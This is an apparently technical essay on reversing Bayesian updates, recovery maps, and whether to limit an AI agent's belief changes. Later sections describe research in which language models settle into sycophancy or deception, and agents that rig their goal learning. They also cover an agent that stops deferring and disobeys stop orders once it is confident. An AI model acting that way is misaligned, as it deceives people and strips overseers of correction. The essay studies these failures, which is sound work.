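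The recovery postulate belongs to the theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, which deals with beliefs that an agent either holds or doesn't. Under the postulate, an agent that drops a belief and then adds it back should end up with everything it believed at the start. Suppose an agent believes that a machine is dangerous, and therefore faulty, because of an engineer's report. The report proves to be a forgery, and the agent gives up the belief that the machine is faulty. Later it learns from a good source that the machine is faulty after all. The postulate requires it to believe again that the machine is dangerous, although its only evidence for that was the forgery. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to the postulate with examples of this kind. A Bayesian in the same position would return to its prior and conditionalize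 on "faulty", which gives a 10% probability of danger.

### Dividing out the evidence

To undo an update, we divide each posterior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescale.

| | Safe | Worn | Dangerous | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior after an alarm | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Likelihood of an alarm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Posterior ÷ likelihood | 6.25 | 0.625 | 0.069 | 6.944 |
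| **Restored prior** | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |

The agent can undo its updates in any order. After two alarms, its odds are 10 : 25 : 9. If either alarm turns out to be false, dividing by 1 : 5 : 9 gives 10 : 5 : 1, the odds after a single alarm. This works because the two alarms were independent given the machine's condition. If one loose wire caused both, the agent has to divide by 1 : 5 : 9 twice.

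A Bayesian that had considered loose wires from the start would not need a separate rule for undoing an update. A loose wire makes an alarm equally probable whatever the machine's condition, so conditionalizing on both the alarm and "the wire was loose" returns the agent to its prior. However, this assumes that loose wires are equally common in safe, worn and dangerous machines. If worn machines have more of them, finding one is evidence of wear, and the agent should not return to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Division gives the right answer only when finding the fault is not evidence about the machine's condition.

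Reversing an update can also require a larger change in belief than the update itself. Silence changes the agent's beliefs by 0.017 nats, but returning from that posterior to the prior takes 0.025 nats by the same measure. An agent limited to 0.02 nats per update could therefore update on a silence and then be unable to reverse that update. Odds-ratio distance is the same in both directions, so a limit on that measure never has this effect.

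If an update gave a hypothesis a likelihood of zero, the agent cannot undo it from the posterior alone. After the inspector reports that the machine is not safe, the posterior is 0 for "safe", 0.9 for "worn" and 0.1 for "dangerous". Restoring the probability of "safe" would mean dividing zero by zero. The posterior still shows that "worn" was nine times as probable as "dangerous", but it would be the same if the prior for "safe" had been 0.10 or 0.99. To recover the prior here, the agent needs a record of the probability it had given the report, which was 0.10. Multiplying the posterior by 0.10 gives 0.09 for "worn" and 0.01 for "dangerous", and the remaining 0.90 belonged to "safe". If a report rules out several hypotheses, the agent also needs to know how the lost probability was divided among them.

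Likelihoods close to zero cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose another inspector reports "not safe" for every faulty machine and, by mistake, for one safe machine in 10,000. After such a report, the probability of "safe" is 0.0009. Dividing by 0.0001 and rescaling restores 0.90, but if the agent's record of the posterior is off by just 0.001, the result can be anything from 0 to 0.95. The error does not grow if we measure it as a ratio of odds. An agent that records its posterior odds to within a factor of two recovers its prior odds to within a factor of two, because it divides the true and recorded odds by the same likelihood ratio. So an agent that may need to undo its updates should store small probabilities as odds or logarithms, without rounding them to a fixed number of decimal places. Keeping likelihoods above a floor, as some update rules do, would also limit the error.

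Restoring an agent's beliefs does not reverse what it did in the meantime. If a broken alarm stayed silent and the agent ran a dangerous machine, restoring its beliefs would not repair any damage to the machine.

### The data processing inequality

When a channel has lost information, we have only the distribution of outputs and no single likelihood to divide by. Many different input distributions may lead to the same output distribution.

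Let p and q be two distributions over the machine's condition x, and let N(y | x) be the probability that a channel gives output y when the condition is x. The channel turns p into a distribution over outputs, Np, where

Np(y) = Σ N(y | x) × p(x),

and it turns q into Nq in the same way. The data processing inequality states that

D(Np || Nq) ≤ D(p || q).

Passing two distributions through the same channel can make them harder to tell apart, but never easier. No summary, filter or analysis of the alarm's readings can contain more information about the machine than the readings themselves.

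The inequality follows from the chain rule for relative entropy, which lets us compare two joint distributions one variable at a time. Imagine two agents with priors p and q who agree about how the channel works. Each has a joint distribution over the condition and the output. If we compare the conditions first, the difference between the joint distributions is D(p || q), and the outputs add nothing because the agents agree on N. If we compare the outputs first, we get D(Np || Nq) plus whatever difference remains about the condition once both agents have seen the output. The two totals must be equal, so

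D(p || q) − D(Np || Nq) = Σ Np(y) × D(p(· | y) || q(· | y)),

where p(· | y) and q(· | y) are the two agents' posteriors after output y. The right side is an average of relative entropies, so it can't be negative.

The left side is the relative entropy lost in the channel. The right side is the disagreement that the agent with prior p expects to remain after both agents see the same output. We can check this with the more worried agent from the earlier comparison, whose prior was 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The two agents start 0.348 nats apart, and their distance becomes 0.478 nats after an alarm or 0.179 nats after silence. The worried agent gives an alarm a probability of 0.30, so it expects 0.30 × 0.478 + 0.70 × 0.179 = 0.269 nats of disagreement to remain. The other 0.079 nats is the relative entropy between the two agents' forecasts of the reading, which give an alarm probabilities of 30%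 and 14.4%.

This also explains how an alarm can drive the two agents further apart. The inequality still holds because it applies only to the average over readings. If both agents had made the same forecast, the worried one would expect the reading to leave the size of their disagreement unchanged.

### The Bayesian recovery map

To restore a distribution from the output, we need a guess about which conditions lay behind it. Bayes's rule supplies one if we choose a reference prior q:

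R(x | y) = N(y | x) × q(x) / Nq(y).

This is the Bayesian recovery map. If we know the output, it gives an ordinary posterior. If we have only a distribution over outputs, it averages the posteriors, weighted by that distribution. The agent did this when a faint noise left it 80% sure that the alarm had sounded. Buscemi (2021) points out in *The Petz Map in Maths, Information Theory, and Physics* that the recovery map is the same as Jeffrey's rule. According to *Fluctuation Theorems with Retrodiction rather than Reverse Processes* (Aw, Buscemi and Scarani, 2021), Jeffrey's rule follows from Bayes's rule if the uncertain clue bears directly only on the output. A faint noise meets this condition if it depends only on whether the alarm sounded. If dangerous machines also rattle, the noise is direct evidence about the machine too, and the rule would miss that.

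Li and Winter (2014), in *Squashed entanglement, k-extendibility, quantum Markov chains, and recovery maps*, prove that this map restores p well whenever the channel has lost little:

D(p || q) − D(Np || Nq) ≥ D(p || RNp),

where RNp is the distribution we get by passing p through the channel and then applying the recovery map. The right side is the error of the restored distribution, so the error is never more than the loss.

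The proof needs one more fact, that relative entropy is convex. If we average several pairs of distributions with the same weights, the two averages differ by no more than the pairs do on average. We know that the loss is the average of D(p(· | y) || q(· | y)), with weights Np(y). Averaging the posteriors p(· | y) with these weights gives back p. Averaging the posteriors q(· | y) with the same weights gives RNp. By convexity, D(p || RNp) is at most the loss. (Li and Winter's own proof uses the concavity of the logarithm, which is also why relative entropy is convex.)

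Suppose the agent has heard an alarm and reports its posterior p using only two categories, "safe" and "faulty". The channel merges "worn" and "dangerous" into "faulty". Someone who knows the agent's prior q then tries to recover p from the report.

| | Safe | Worn | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, q | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after an alarm, p | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| In the report | 0.625 | 0.375 (faulty) | |
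| Restored distribution, RNp | 0.625 | 0.3375 | 0.0375 |

The recovery map splits the 0.375 for "faulty" in the prior's ratio of 9 to 1. As with the gauge that showed only "fine" or "faulty", merging the categories lowers the relative entropy from 0.2756 to 0.2678 nats, a loss of 0.0079. The relative entropy from the restored distribution to the true posterior is also 0.0079 nats, so the bound holds with equality. Li and Winter show that this happens whenever the channel is deterministic, because each condition then leads to only one output, and averaging over outputs never mixes two nonzero probabilities for the same condition.

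By this measure, the report lost less than 3% of the change the alarm had made, but the probability of danger fell from 6.25% to 3.75%. The expected payoff of running the machine rose from −0.625 to −0.125, but the agent would still stop it.

The vibration sensor is a worse case, because it moves probability only from "worn" to "dangerous". The two-category report gives 0.90 for "safe" and 0.10 for "faulty", as it would have before the sensor tripped. The recovery map therefore returns the prior, and anyone who relied on the restored distribution would run a machine that the agent had good reason to stop. The loss is only 0.075 nats, but that is the whole belief change the sensor produced.

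With a random channel, the error is usually smaller than the loss. For example, let the channel be the alarm, p the worried agent's prior and q the first agent's prior. The recovery map averages the first agent's posteriors, with weights of 30% for an alarm and 70% for silence, which gives 0.850, 0.131 and 0.020. This is 0.204 nats from the worried agent's prior, compared with a loss of 0.269. Buscemi notes that the bound becomes an equality if we keep the outputs in the comparison. The loss is exactly the relative entropy between two joint distributions of condition and output, one built forward from p using the channel and the other backward from Np using the recovery map. Ignoring the output reduces this relative entropy from 0.269 to 0.204.

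By Pinsker's inequality, if the loss is 0.0079 nats, every event's restored probability is within 0.063 of the original. Like any limit on relative entropy, this gives little protection against a report that leaves out a rare catastrophe.

### Sufficiency

Restoration is exact when the loss is zero. The two agents then agree completely about the condition after every output that the agent with prior p considers possible. In the two-category report, this agreement would require the posterior to have the same ratio of "worn" to "dangerous" as the prior. Statisticians call such an output sufficient for telling p from q. Conversely, if any channel can restore both p and q from their outputs, the loss is zero by the data processing inequality, so the Bayesian recovery map restores them too.

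Sufficient summaries are common in statistics. If an agent records ten readings that each depend only on a machine's fixed condition, the number of alarms is sufficient. Once the agent knows the count, the order of the readings has the same distribution for safe, worn and dangerous machines, so the agent can discard it.

But a summary is sufficient only for the hypotheses the agent was considering when it made the summary. Suppose the agent later considers whether a safe machine became dangerous halfway through. Under this hypothesis, five silences followed by five alarms have a probability of 0.35, while the reverse order has a probability of one in ten billion. Both sequences contain five alarms, so an agent that kept only counts can't test the new hypothesis against its old data, even if it also stored its priors and likelihoods.

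A cruder summary loses information even if the original hypotheses are right. The agent expects to learn about 0.098 nats from two readings. If a monitor reports only whether there was at least one alarm, the agent loses about a quarter of this on average, or about 0.026 nats. The loss is much larger in the worst case, where two alarms would have raised the probability of danger to 0.20, but after a report of "at least one" it is 0.04. For cases like this, a special form of Li and Winter's result shows that if someone filled in the missing count with a random draw that depended only on the summary, the joint distribution of condition, summary and count would be exactly 0.026 nats from the true one.

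Restoring a distribution is also different from finding out about a particular machine. Fullwood and Parzygnat (2021), in *The information loss of a stochastic map*, define the information loss of a channel as

K = H(p) − H(Np) + Σ p(x) × H(N(· | x)),

where H is entropy. This works out as the uncertainty about the input that remains, on average, after someone has seen the output. For the alarm it is 0.304 nats, the agent's expected uncertainty after a reading. For the two-category report after an alarm, it is 0.169 nats, more than twenty times the 0.0079 nats in the recovery bound. The recovery map gets the proportion of dangerous machines roughly right but can't identify which faulty machine is dangerous.

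Fullwood and Parzygnat prove that, up to a constant factor, their measure of information loss is the only one with the following properties. It is never negative, it changes smoothly, and it is zero for a process that starts with no uncertainty. When a coin toss decides which of two processes runs, the loss is the weighted average of their losses, as in Baez and Fritz's theorem. Losses from two successive steps add up when the intermediate result can be worked out from the first input and the last output, but not in general. The two also show that if losses had to add up without this restriction, any measure that extends the usual one to random channels would sometimes be negative.

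### Whether Bayes's rule gives the best recovery

The recovery bound guarantees that the Bayesian map does reasonably well, which leaves open whether another map does better. Surace and Scandi (2022), in *State retrieval beyond Bayes' retrodiction*, argue that one often does. They list what a recovery map should satisfy:

- It must be a genuine channel, one that turns probabilities into probabilities.
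- If the original channel has an inverse that is also a channel, the recovery map must be that inverse.
- It must restore the reference prior exactly.
- For a system that starts in the reference prior, the round trip through both maps must look the same forwards and backwards.
- The round trip must not flip or rotate the space of distributions, since anyone could improve the result by turning it back.

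The Bayesian map meets all these conditions, but so do many others. Surace and Scandi choose the one whose round trip (the channel followed by the map) shrinks the space of distributions least, as measured by a determinant. In their plotted examples, with two or three states and randomly chosen channels and priors, this map restored distributions closer to the original than the Bayesian map did, as measured by relative entropy. They also prove that a larger determinant lowers an upper bound on the average error, although this doesn't guarantee a lower error.

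Bayes's rule does worse than Surace and Scandi's criterion with the device that reverses each alarm reading with probability 1/4. Suppose the reference prior gives alarm and silence equal probability, but the alarm really sounds 90% of the time. The device then reports an alarm 70% of the time. The Bayesian map gives each report a probability of 3/4 of being right, so it restores a rate of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Surace and Scandi's criterion selects the map that leaves the reports unchanged, so it restores a rate of 70%, which is closer to the true 90%.

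This isn't a good reason for an agent to give up Bayes's rule. Leaving the reports alone means treating each reported alarm as certain, when on the reference prior one in four is false. The Bayesian map gives the right degree of confidence in each report if the prior is right. Surace and Scandi's map stays closer to the original when the true distribution is far from the prior. If we only want the overall rate and have many reports, we can do better than both maps by solving for the true rate, as in the survey with the embarrassing question, which gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.90. Surace and Scandi exclude this calculation because it isn't a channel. For a device that reported only alarms, it would give a "rate" of 1.5. The calculation also needs an accurate output distribution, and it doesn't work on the two-category report because merging has no inverse.

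Surace and Scandi also found numerical evidence that one further condition singles out the Bayesian map for ordinary probabilities. The condition is that reversing the reversal must give back the original channel. The Bayesian map satisfies it, but the reversal in the example doesn't, because the reverse of "leave the reports alone" is "leave the reports alone", not the original device.

In *Axioms for retrodiction*, Parzygnat and Buscemi (2022) propose axioms for inferring the past. The inference must take the predicted output back to the prior, and for a reversible process it must be the inverse of that process. If a reading passes through two channels in succession, reasoning back through the second and then the first must also give the same answer as reasoning back through both at once. Bayes's rule does this for ordinary probabilities. Without this property, an agent whose records go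 through several layers of summary would restore beliefs that depend on how it grouped the layers. Of the quantum versions Parzygnat and Buscemi examined, only one meets all the axioms, but they leave open whether any others do.

As a third argument, Buscemi points out that Bai, Buscemi and Scarani later derived the quantum version of Bayes's rule from the principle that an agent should change its beliefs as little as the new data allow. These arguments make a good case for the Bayesian map as a rule of inference, but they don't show that it minimises the error of a restored distribution, and Surace and Scandi's examples suggest that it often doesn't.

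### How much the prior matters

The Bayesian map also requires a reference prior, and the distribution it restores depends on that prior. If the more worried agent received the two-category report after an alarm, it would split the 0.375 for "faulty" in its own ratio of 3 to 1. The restored probability of danger would be 9.4%, compared with 3.75% under the first agent's prior and 6.25% in the original posterior.

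Liu, Aw and Scarani (2025), in *Irreversibility of linear maps in terms of Subjectivity & Geometry*, propose to measure how irreversible a channel is by this dependence, which they call its Bayesian subjectivity. They build recovery maps from pairs of reference priors drawn from the whole range of possible priors, measure the distance between the two maps in each pair, and average. For channels that leave the number of states unchanged, they identify the two extremes:

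- The recovery map is the same for every prior exactly when the channel only relabels the states, so that each input leads to one output and each output comes from one input.
- The recovery map always returns the reference prior exactly when the output has the same distribution whatever the input, so that it carries no information.

Many channels can be only partly undone without a prior. Suppose machines deteriorate but nobody repairs them. A machine that is safe today was certainly safe last year, whatever prior we use, but a dangerous machine could have been in any condition last year, so inferring its past condition requires a prior.

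Liu and colleagues take up an idea of the physicist Satosi Watanabe, who, according to Buscemi, in 1965 attributed the one-way character of physical processes to our inability to infer the past from the present. The idea matters in practice for an agent with lossy records, because whoever restores them fills in the missing detail from a prior. If that prior understates the danger, the restored beliefs will too. The agent can avoid this by storing the ratio of "worn" to "dangerous" along with the report.

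### The quantum results

The term "recovery map" comes from quantum information theory, where density matrices take the place of probability distributions. The order in which we multiply these matrices can affect the result, so Bayes's rule has no single obvious counterpart. In the 1980s, Dénes Petz proved that a quantum channel preserves the relative entropy of two states exactly when some channel restores both. He also gave a formula for that channel, now called the Petz recovery map, which reduces to the Bayesian recovery map for ordinary probabilities. Li and Winter's bound does not carry over to quantum states, and numerical counterexamples exist even for qubits, the smallest quantum systems. Hirche (2018), in *From asymptotic hypothesis testing to entropy inequalities*, credits Omar Fawzi and Renato Renner with the first breakthrough on a weaker bound, which replaces relative entropy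 with fidelity, a measure of how close two states are. Later researchers proved a bound of this kind for an average of modified Petz maps. Bhattacharya (2023), in *Approximate recoverability and the quantum data processing inequality*, used two-by-two matrices to show that the plain Petz map doesn't always satisfy it.

Yang (2026), in *Quantum data processing equality*, gives an exact formula for the loss of relative entropy in a quantum channel. One part of the loss limits the average error of the modified Petz maps. The other measures how badly the channel preserves the relation between the two states' "modular dynamics", the evolution determined by each state's density matrix. Earlier bounds in effect dropped this second part. For ordinary probabilities, the chain rule already gives an exact formula in one line. Yang used the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro to obtain the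 results and takes full responsibility for their correctness. The preprint is very new, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

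## Arguments for and against limiting an agent's updating

Undoing an update repairs the agent's beliefs after evidence is found to be bad. A limit on updating would act earlier, by making the agent respond less to evidence than Bayes's rule requires. The strongest argument against such a limit is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff, by the agent's own estimate.

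### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a racehorse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else we know about the race. Ayer asked why we should use the second probability when betting if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had made arguments like Good's before him. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

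The proof is short. For each act a and each possible piece of evidence e, let

f(a, e) = Σ p(h) × p(e | h) × u(a, h),

where u(a, h) is the payoff of the act if hypothesis h is true and the sum runs over the hypotheses. An agent that ignores the evidence has to choose one act for every case, so it expects the largest total of f(a, e) over all e that any single act offers. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each e separately. For every e, that act does at least as well as the fixed one, so the total cannot be lower. It is higher unless some single act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

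| f(a, e) | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | −0.09 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Stop the machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each reading | 0 | 0.79 | **0.79** |

An agent with a limit on its updating also chooses an act after each reading, so it cannot expect more than 0.79. If the limit is so strict that the agent runs the machine even after an alarm, its expected payoff falls back to 0.70. A looser limit might not reduce the payoff in this example, because the agent stops the machine once the ratio of "safe" to "dangerous" falls below 20, and Bayes's rule lowers it to 10 after an alarm. So the agent never expects to gain from a limit, and it expects to lose if the limit makes it choose a worse act. It would therefore have a reason to remove the limit if it could.

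Good extended the argument to evidence the agent already has. Checking its own records is also an observation and usually takes little effort, so the agent has no more reason to ignore them than to ignore the alarm.

The theorem assumes that looking is free and has no side effects. That can fail when other people react to the agent's having looked. For example, a buyer may refuse to deal with a seller who has already heard the alarm. The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 1% and 5%", under the plausible decision theories now available for them. That result depends partly on how such an agent should plan a series of choices, which is open to dispute.

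Four other premises matter more for safety:

- The agent's likelihoods are right.
- Nobody has chosen the evidence to mislead the agent.
- The agent's acts do not steer what it learns about its own goal.
- The agent's payoff is the one that matters to other people.

The proof doesn't need most of these, because it concerns only what the agent itself expects, but anyone else who wants to rely on the theorem needs all four.

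### Wrong likelihoods

Suppose someone has wired the alarm backwards, so that it sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous. The agent doesn't know this, so it stops the machine after an alarm, runs it after silence, and expects a payoff of 0.79. Its true expected payoff is 0.90 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × (−20) = −0.09. With a limit strict enough to make it ignore the alarm, its expected payoff would have been 0.70.

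So a limit can protect an agent whose likelihoods are wrong, but correcting the likelihoods is better. An agent that knew about the wiring would run the machine after an alarm, stop it after silence, and get 0.79. If the agent only suspected that the wiring was backwards, giving this more than about a 10% chance, Bayes's rule alone would lead it to keep the machine running after an alarm. Doubt about the wiring weakens the agent's response only to the suspect alarm, whereas a general limit also weakens its response to alarms that work.

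With repeated readings, wrong likelihoods can make an agent certain of something false. The reason lies in how likelihoods add up. If an agent treats t readings as independent, then for each hypothesis

ln(probability of the readings) = −t × D(observed frequencies || hypothesis's forecast) + a term that is the same for every hypothesis.

The hypothesis whose forecast is closest to the observed frequencies in relative entropy therefore ends up the most probable, even if none of the hypotheses is true. The statistician Robert Berk proved a long-run result of this kind in 1966. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, show how fast this happens. Given mild conditions on the prior, the odds in favour of the hypotheses whose relative entropy is within ε of the smallest grow at least as fast as a constant times e^(αεt), for any α below 1. The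 bound holds for every possible run of readings, whatever process produced it.

Suppose a machine is dangerous, but a weak battery makes its alarm sound only 20% of the time. The relative entropy from the alarm's true rate to the rate forecast under each hypothesis is 0.044 nats for "safe", 0.193 for "worn" and 1.363 for "dangerous". After 100 readings with 20 alarms, the odds of "safe" against "worn" have grown by a factor of about 2.8 million, and those of "safe" against "dangerous" by far more, so the agent is almost certain that a dangerous machine is safe.

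A limit on relative entropy would not have prevented this. Moving from the prior to complete certainty that the machine is safe takes only −ln 0.90 = 0.105 nats, while the full update on a single alarm takes 0.276. A ceiling of 0.2 nats, measured from the original prior, would therefore allow the false certainty but block the full response to a genuine alarm. A limit on the total odds-ratio distance would stop the agent from becoming certain, but the agent would still favor the wrong conclusion.

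Checking the hypotheses against the data works better. A safe machine should sound its alarm about 10 times in 100 readings, with a standard deviation of 3, so 20 alarms would be surprising, and even more surprising from a worn or dangerous machine. This poor fit is a reason to add a hypothesis about the battery. More data alone would not help and may not even settle the agent's beliefs, as with the alarm that sounded 26.75% of the time.

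### Acts that hide the agent's mistake

The battery example assumes that the readings arrive whatever the agent does. Often an agent's acts determine what it sees, and then it may never see evidence that its hypotheses are wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic theory of this problem to AI systems. In the theory, an agent acts, adopts the hypothesis that best fits the results, and then chooses the best act under that hypothesis. An act is stable, or a Berk–Nash equilibrium, if its results lead the agent to choose it again.

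Their first case is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree or be honest, and it wants approval. Its mistake is to treat agreement and honesty as two ends of one scale, so that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting value is

θ = π × (true approval rate for agreement) + (1 − π) × (1 − true approval rate for honesty),

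and the agent prefers agreement whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. An agent without the mistaken assumption would learn to be honest. If an agent with the assumption always agrees, it settles on θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. If it is always honest, it settles on θ = 0.2 and stays honest. If it starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time, it will drift toward always agreeing. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour exactly when users approve of honesty more than 50% of the time and of agreement less than 50% of the time. If both rates are below 50%, neither behaviour is stable and the agent can alternate between them.

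Limiting belief change doesn't help the agent that always agrees, because its beliefs have stopped changing. Checking the fit doesn't reveal the error either, because the agent forecasts 60% approval for agreeing and gets 60%, while its error is about honesty, which it never tries. If it were honest in one round out of ten, the best fit would be θ = 0.56, so it would still prefer to agree. But it would forecast 44% approval for honesty and get 80%, which would expose the faulty assumption. The remedy is to try honesty and to use hypotheses that let the two approval rates vary separately.

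In the second case, the agent chooses between honesty, which yields a certain payoff of 10, and deception, which yields 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 0.45. If the agent's hypotheses cover only probabilities from 0 to 0.1, it always deceives, because the best-fitting hypothesis is 0.1 however often people catch it. If all its hypotheses are above 0.45, it never deceives. If it has hypotheses on both sides of 0.45 and the true probability is above 0.45, honesty is stable but fragile, because an honest agent gets no evidence about detection and could come to think the risk is low.

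Xu and colleagues tested both cases on six language models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model chose between two acts for 50 rounds and could see its ten most recent results. In the sycophancy task, the models were reliably honest only in the region the theory predicts, and they switched most often when both approval rates were low. A model that repeated an act after winning approval and switched otherwise would behave in much the same way, so the result is weak evidence for this particular theory. In the deception task, models with overconfident beliefs deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. However, the researchers had put those beliefs in the models' standing instructions, and the models may just have been following them.

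Xu and colleagues propose designing agents that cannot represent dangerously optimistic hypotheses. This limits which beliefs an agent can reach, but not how far its beliefs can move in one update. The restriction can make an agent do worse. An agent that could never think the machine more than 20 times as likely to be safe as dangerous would never run it, and would get 0 instead of 0.79. The deception case is also a reason to be cautious about limits in general. The agent that always deceives is one whose estimate of the risk cannot rise above 0.1, and a larger change in belief would have made it honest.

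### Evidence chosen to mislead

An adversary can also exploit an agent's likelihoods without tampering with the alarm. Suppose the agent has heard one alarm and stopped the machine, so the ratio of "safe" to "dangerous" is 10. The machine's seller takes ten more readings in private and shows the agent only one, in which the alarm was silent. If the agent treats this as an ordinary reading, the ratio rises to 90 and the agent runs the machine.

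The agent needs the probability that the seller would have at least one silence to show. This is almost 1 for a safe machine and 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65 for a dangerous one, so the ratio should rise only from 10 to about 15. Running the machine then has an expected payoff of −0.19, so the agent should leave it off.

If each report could change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of three, the ratio would still have reached 30, and the agent would have run the machine. A limit of 1.5 would have kept the ratio to 15 after one report, but a second report would have raised it to 22.5. A limit per report forces the adversary to supply more reports, which is useful mainly if someone inspects the machine in the meantime.

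A limit on the total influence of one source is more promising, and ordinary Bayesian updating can produce one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance, whatever the machine's condition, that a forger controls the source and would have sent exactly the messages the agent received. Every hypothesis then gives those messages a probability between 0.1 and 1. Together, the messages can change the odds between any two hypotheses by at most a factor of ten, however many there are and however convincing they look. To change the odds further, the agent needs evidence from an independent source or a check that rules out forgery.

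### Steering what the agent learns about its goal

So far the agent has known its payoffs, but many designs have an AI system learn from people what to aim for while it is already acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong. In its framework, a reward function gives a payoff to every complete history of acts and observations, and a learning process assigns a probability P(R | s) to each reward function R after each such history s. The paper defines two conditions on this process.

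A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

P(R | s) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | s)

for every reward function and every complete history. The sum runs over the environments, and P(μ | s) is the agent's ordinary Bayesian posterior. Learning about the goal is then just learning about the world.

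A process for learning goals is unriggable if the agent cannot push its expected goal in any direction. Let E(s) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by P(R | s). From any point in any history, every policy the agent could follow must give the same expected final value of E(s). The expected goal is then a martingale, like a Bayesian's probabilities for ordinary hypotheses. A Bayesian's probabilities have this property automatically, under any plan, if its hypotheses concern facts its actions don't change, but a process for learning goals may lack it because its designers can choose P(R | s) as they like.

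Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability, the process is unriggable, because asking either one leads to banking half the time. It is still influenceable, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on whom the child asks, so no fixed rule about the environment can determine it. If the child knows in advance that the parents will give those answers, the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother.

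The same thing could happen with the machine. Suppose the agent takes its payoffs from one person's answer, and it knows the safety officer would put the loss from running a dangerous machine at 20 and the production manager would put it at 2. After an alarm, the agent would stop the machine if it used the officer's answer, for a payoff of 0. With the manager's answer, running the machine would have an expected payoff of 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.50, so the agent asks the manager and runs the machine.

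An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that loses reward under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both goals, the child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Such an agent may also refuse to learn. In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent knew it. As long as it asked neither, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it pursued the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by this mixed goal, but −0.1 by the goal both parents would have named. Good's theorem rules out this avoidance of nearly free evidence for an agent with fixed payoffs.

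Unriggability alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and aims to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will aim for the other side to win. The goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. They also prove that, given a rich enough set of environments, every unriggable process has the same expected goals as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process can contain goals nobody intended. For the parents who answer at random, one such goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

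Limiting the size of belief change does not separate good learning from bad in this example. An answer moves the child from 50% to certainty, a change of 0.693 nats, whether the parents agree or answer at random. The agent that refuses to ask does not change its beliefs, so it would satisfy any limit.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. An agent might be told to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. It could still write its own message, but doing so would teach it nothing about its goal. In the simulation with the two parents, such an agent pursued the doctor's reward and scored 0.9. But designers must settle the definition in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly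 be riggable.

### Payoffs that differ from other people's

If an agent's payoffs differ from people's, better information may only help it pursue the wrong goal. One response is to leave the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an order to stop as evidence about their wishes and obeys it. But this reason to obey weakens as the agent learns what people want, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

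Suppose an act is worth +1 to people if they want it and −1 if they don't, and the agent is 60% sure that they want it. A supervisor who knows their wishes gives the wrong order 5% of the time. If the agent acts without permission, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it acts only with permission, it expects 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55, so it defers. Later evidence makes it 99% sure. Acting without permission is now worth 0.98 and deferring 0.94. Even after an order to stop, the agent would be 84% sure that people want the act, so it would disobey. The agent stops deferring when its confidence exceeds the supervisor's 95% reliability.

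A commenter on the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* thinks this is not a fault, provided the agent has learned correctly. The agent would then be aligned with people's wishes but not corrigible, meaning that it would not let them correct it or switch it off. The commenter worries more that the agent's prior may leave out what people really want, and that nothing in the world determines how probable their behaviour is under each possible set of wishes. Such errors would make the problem worse because, as with the weak battery, the agent could grow confident in the nearest wrong hypothesis and stop deferring just when people most needed to correct it.

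The best case for limiting belief change is that an agent that could never become more than 95% sure would always defer. For an agent that starts at 60%, this cap amounts to a limit of 0.33 nats of relative entropy, or a factor of 12.7 in the odds. The limit must apply to the total distance from the original belief, because a limit on each update would only delay the change. However, the agent would also keep obeying mistaken orders about matters it had rightly settled.

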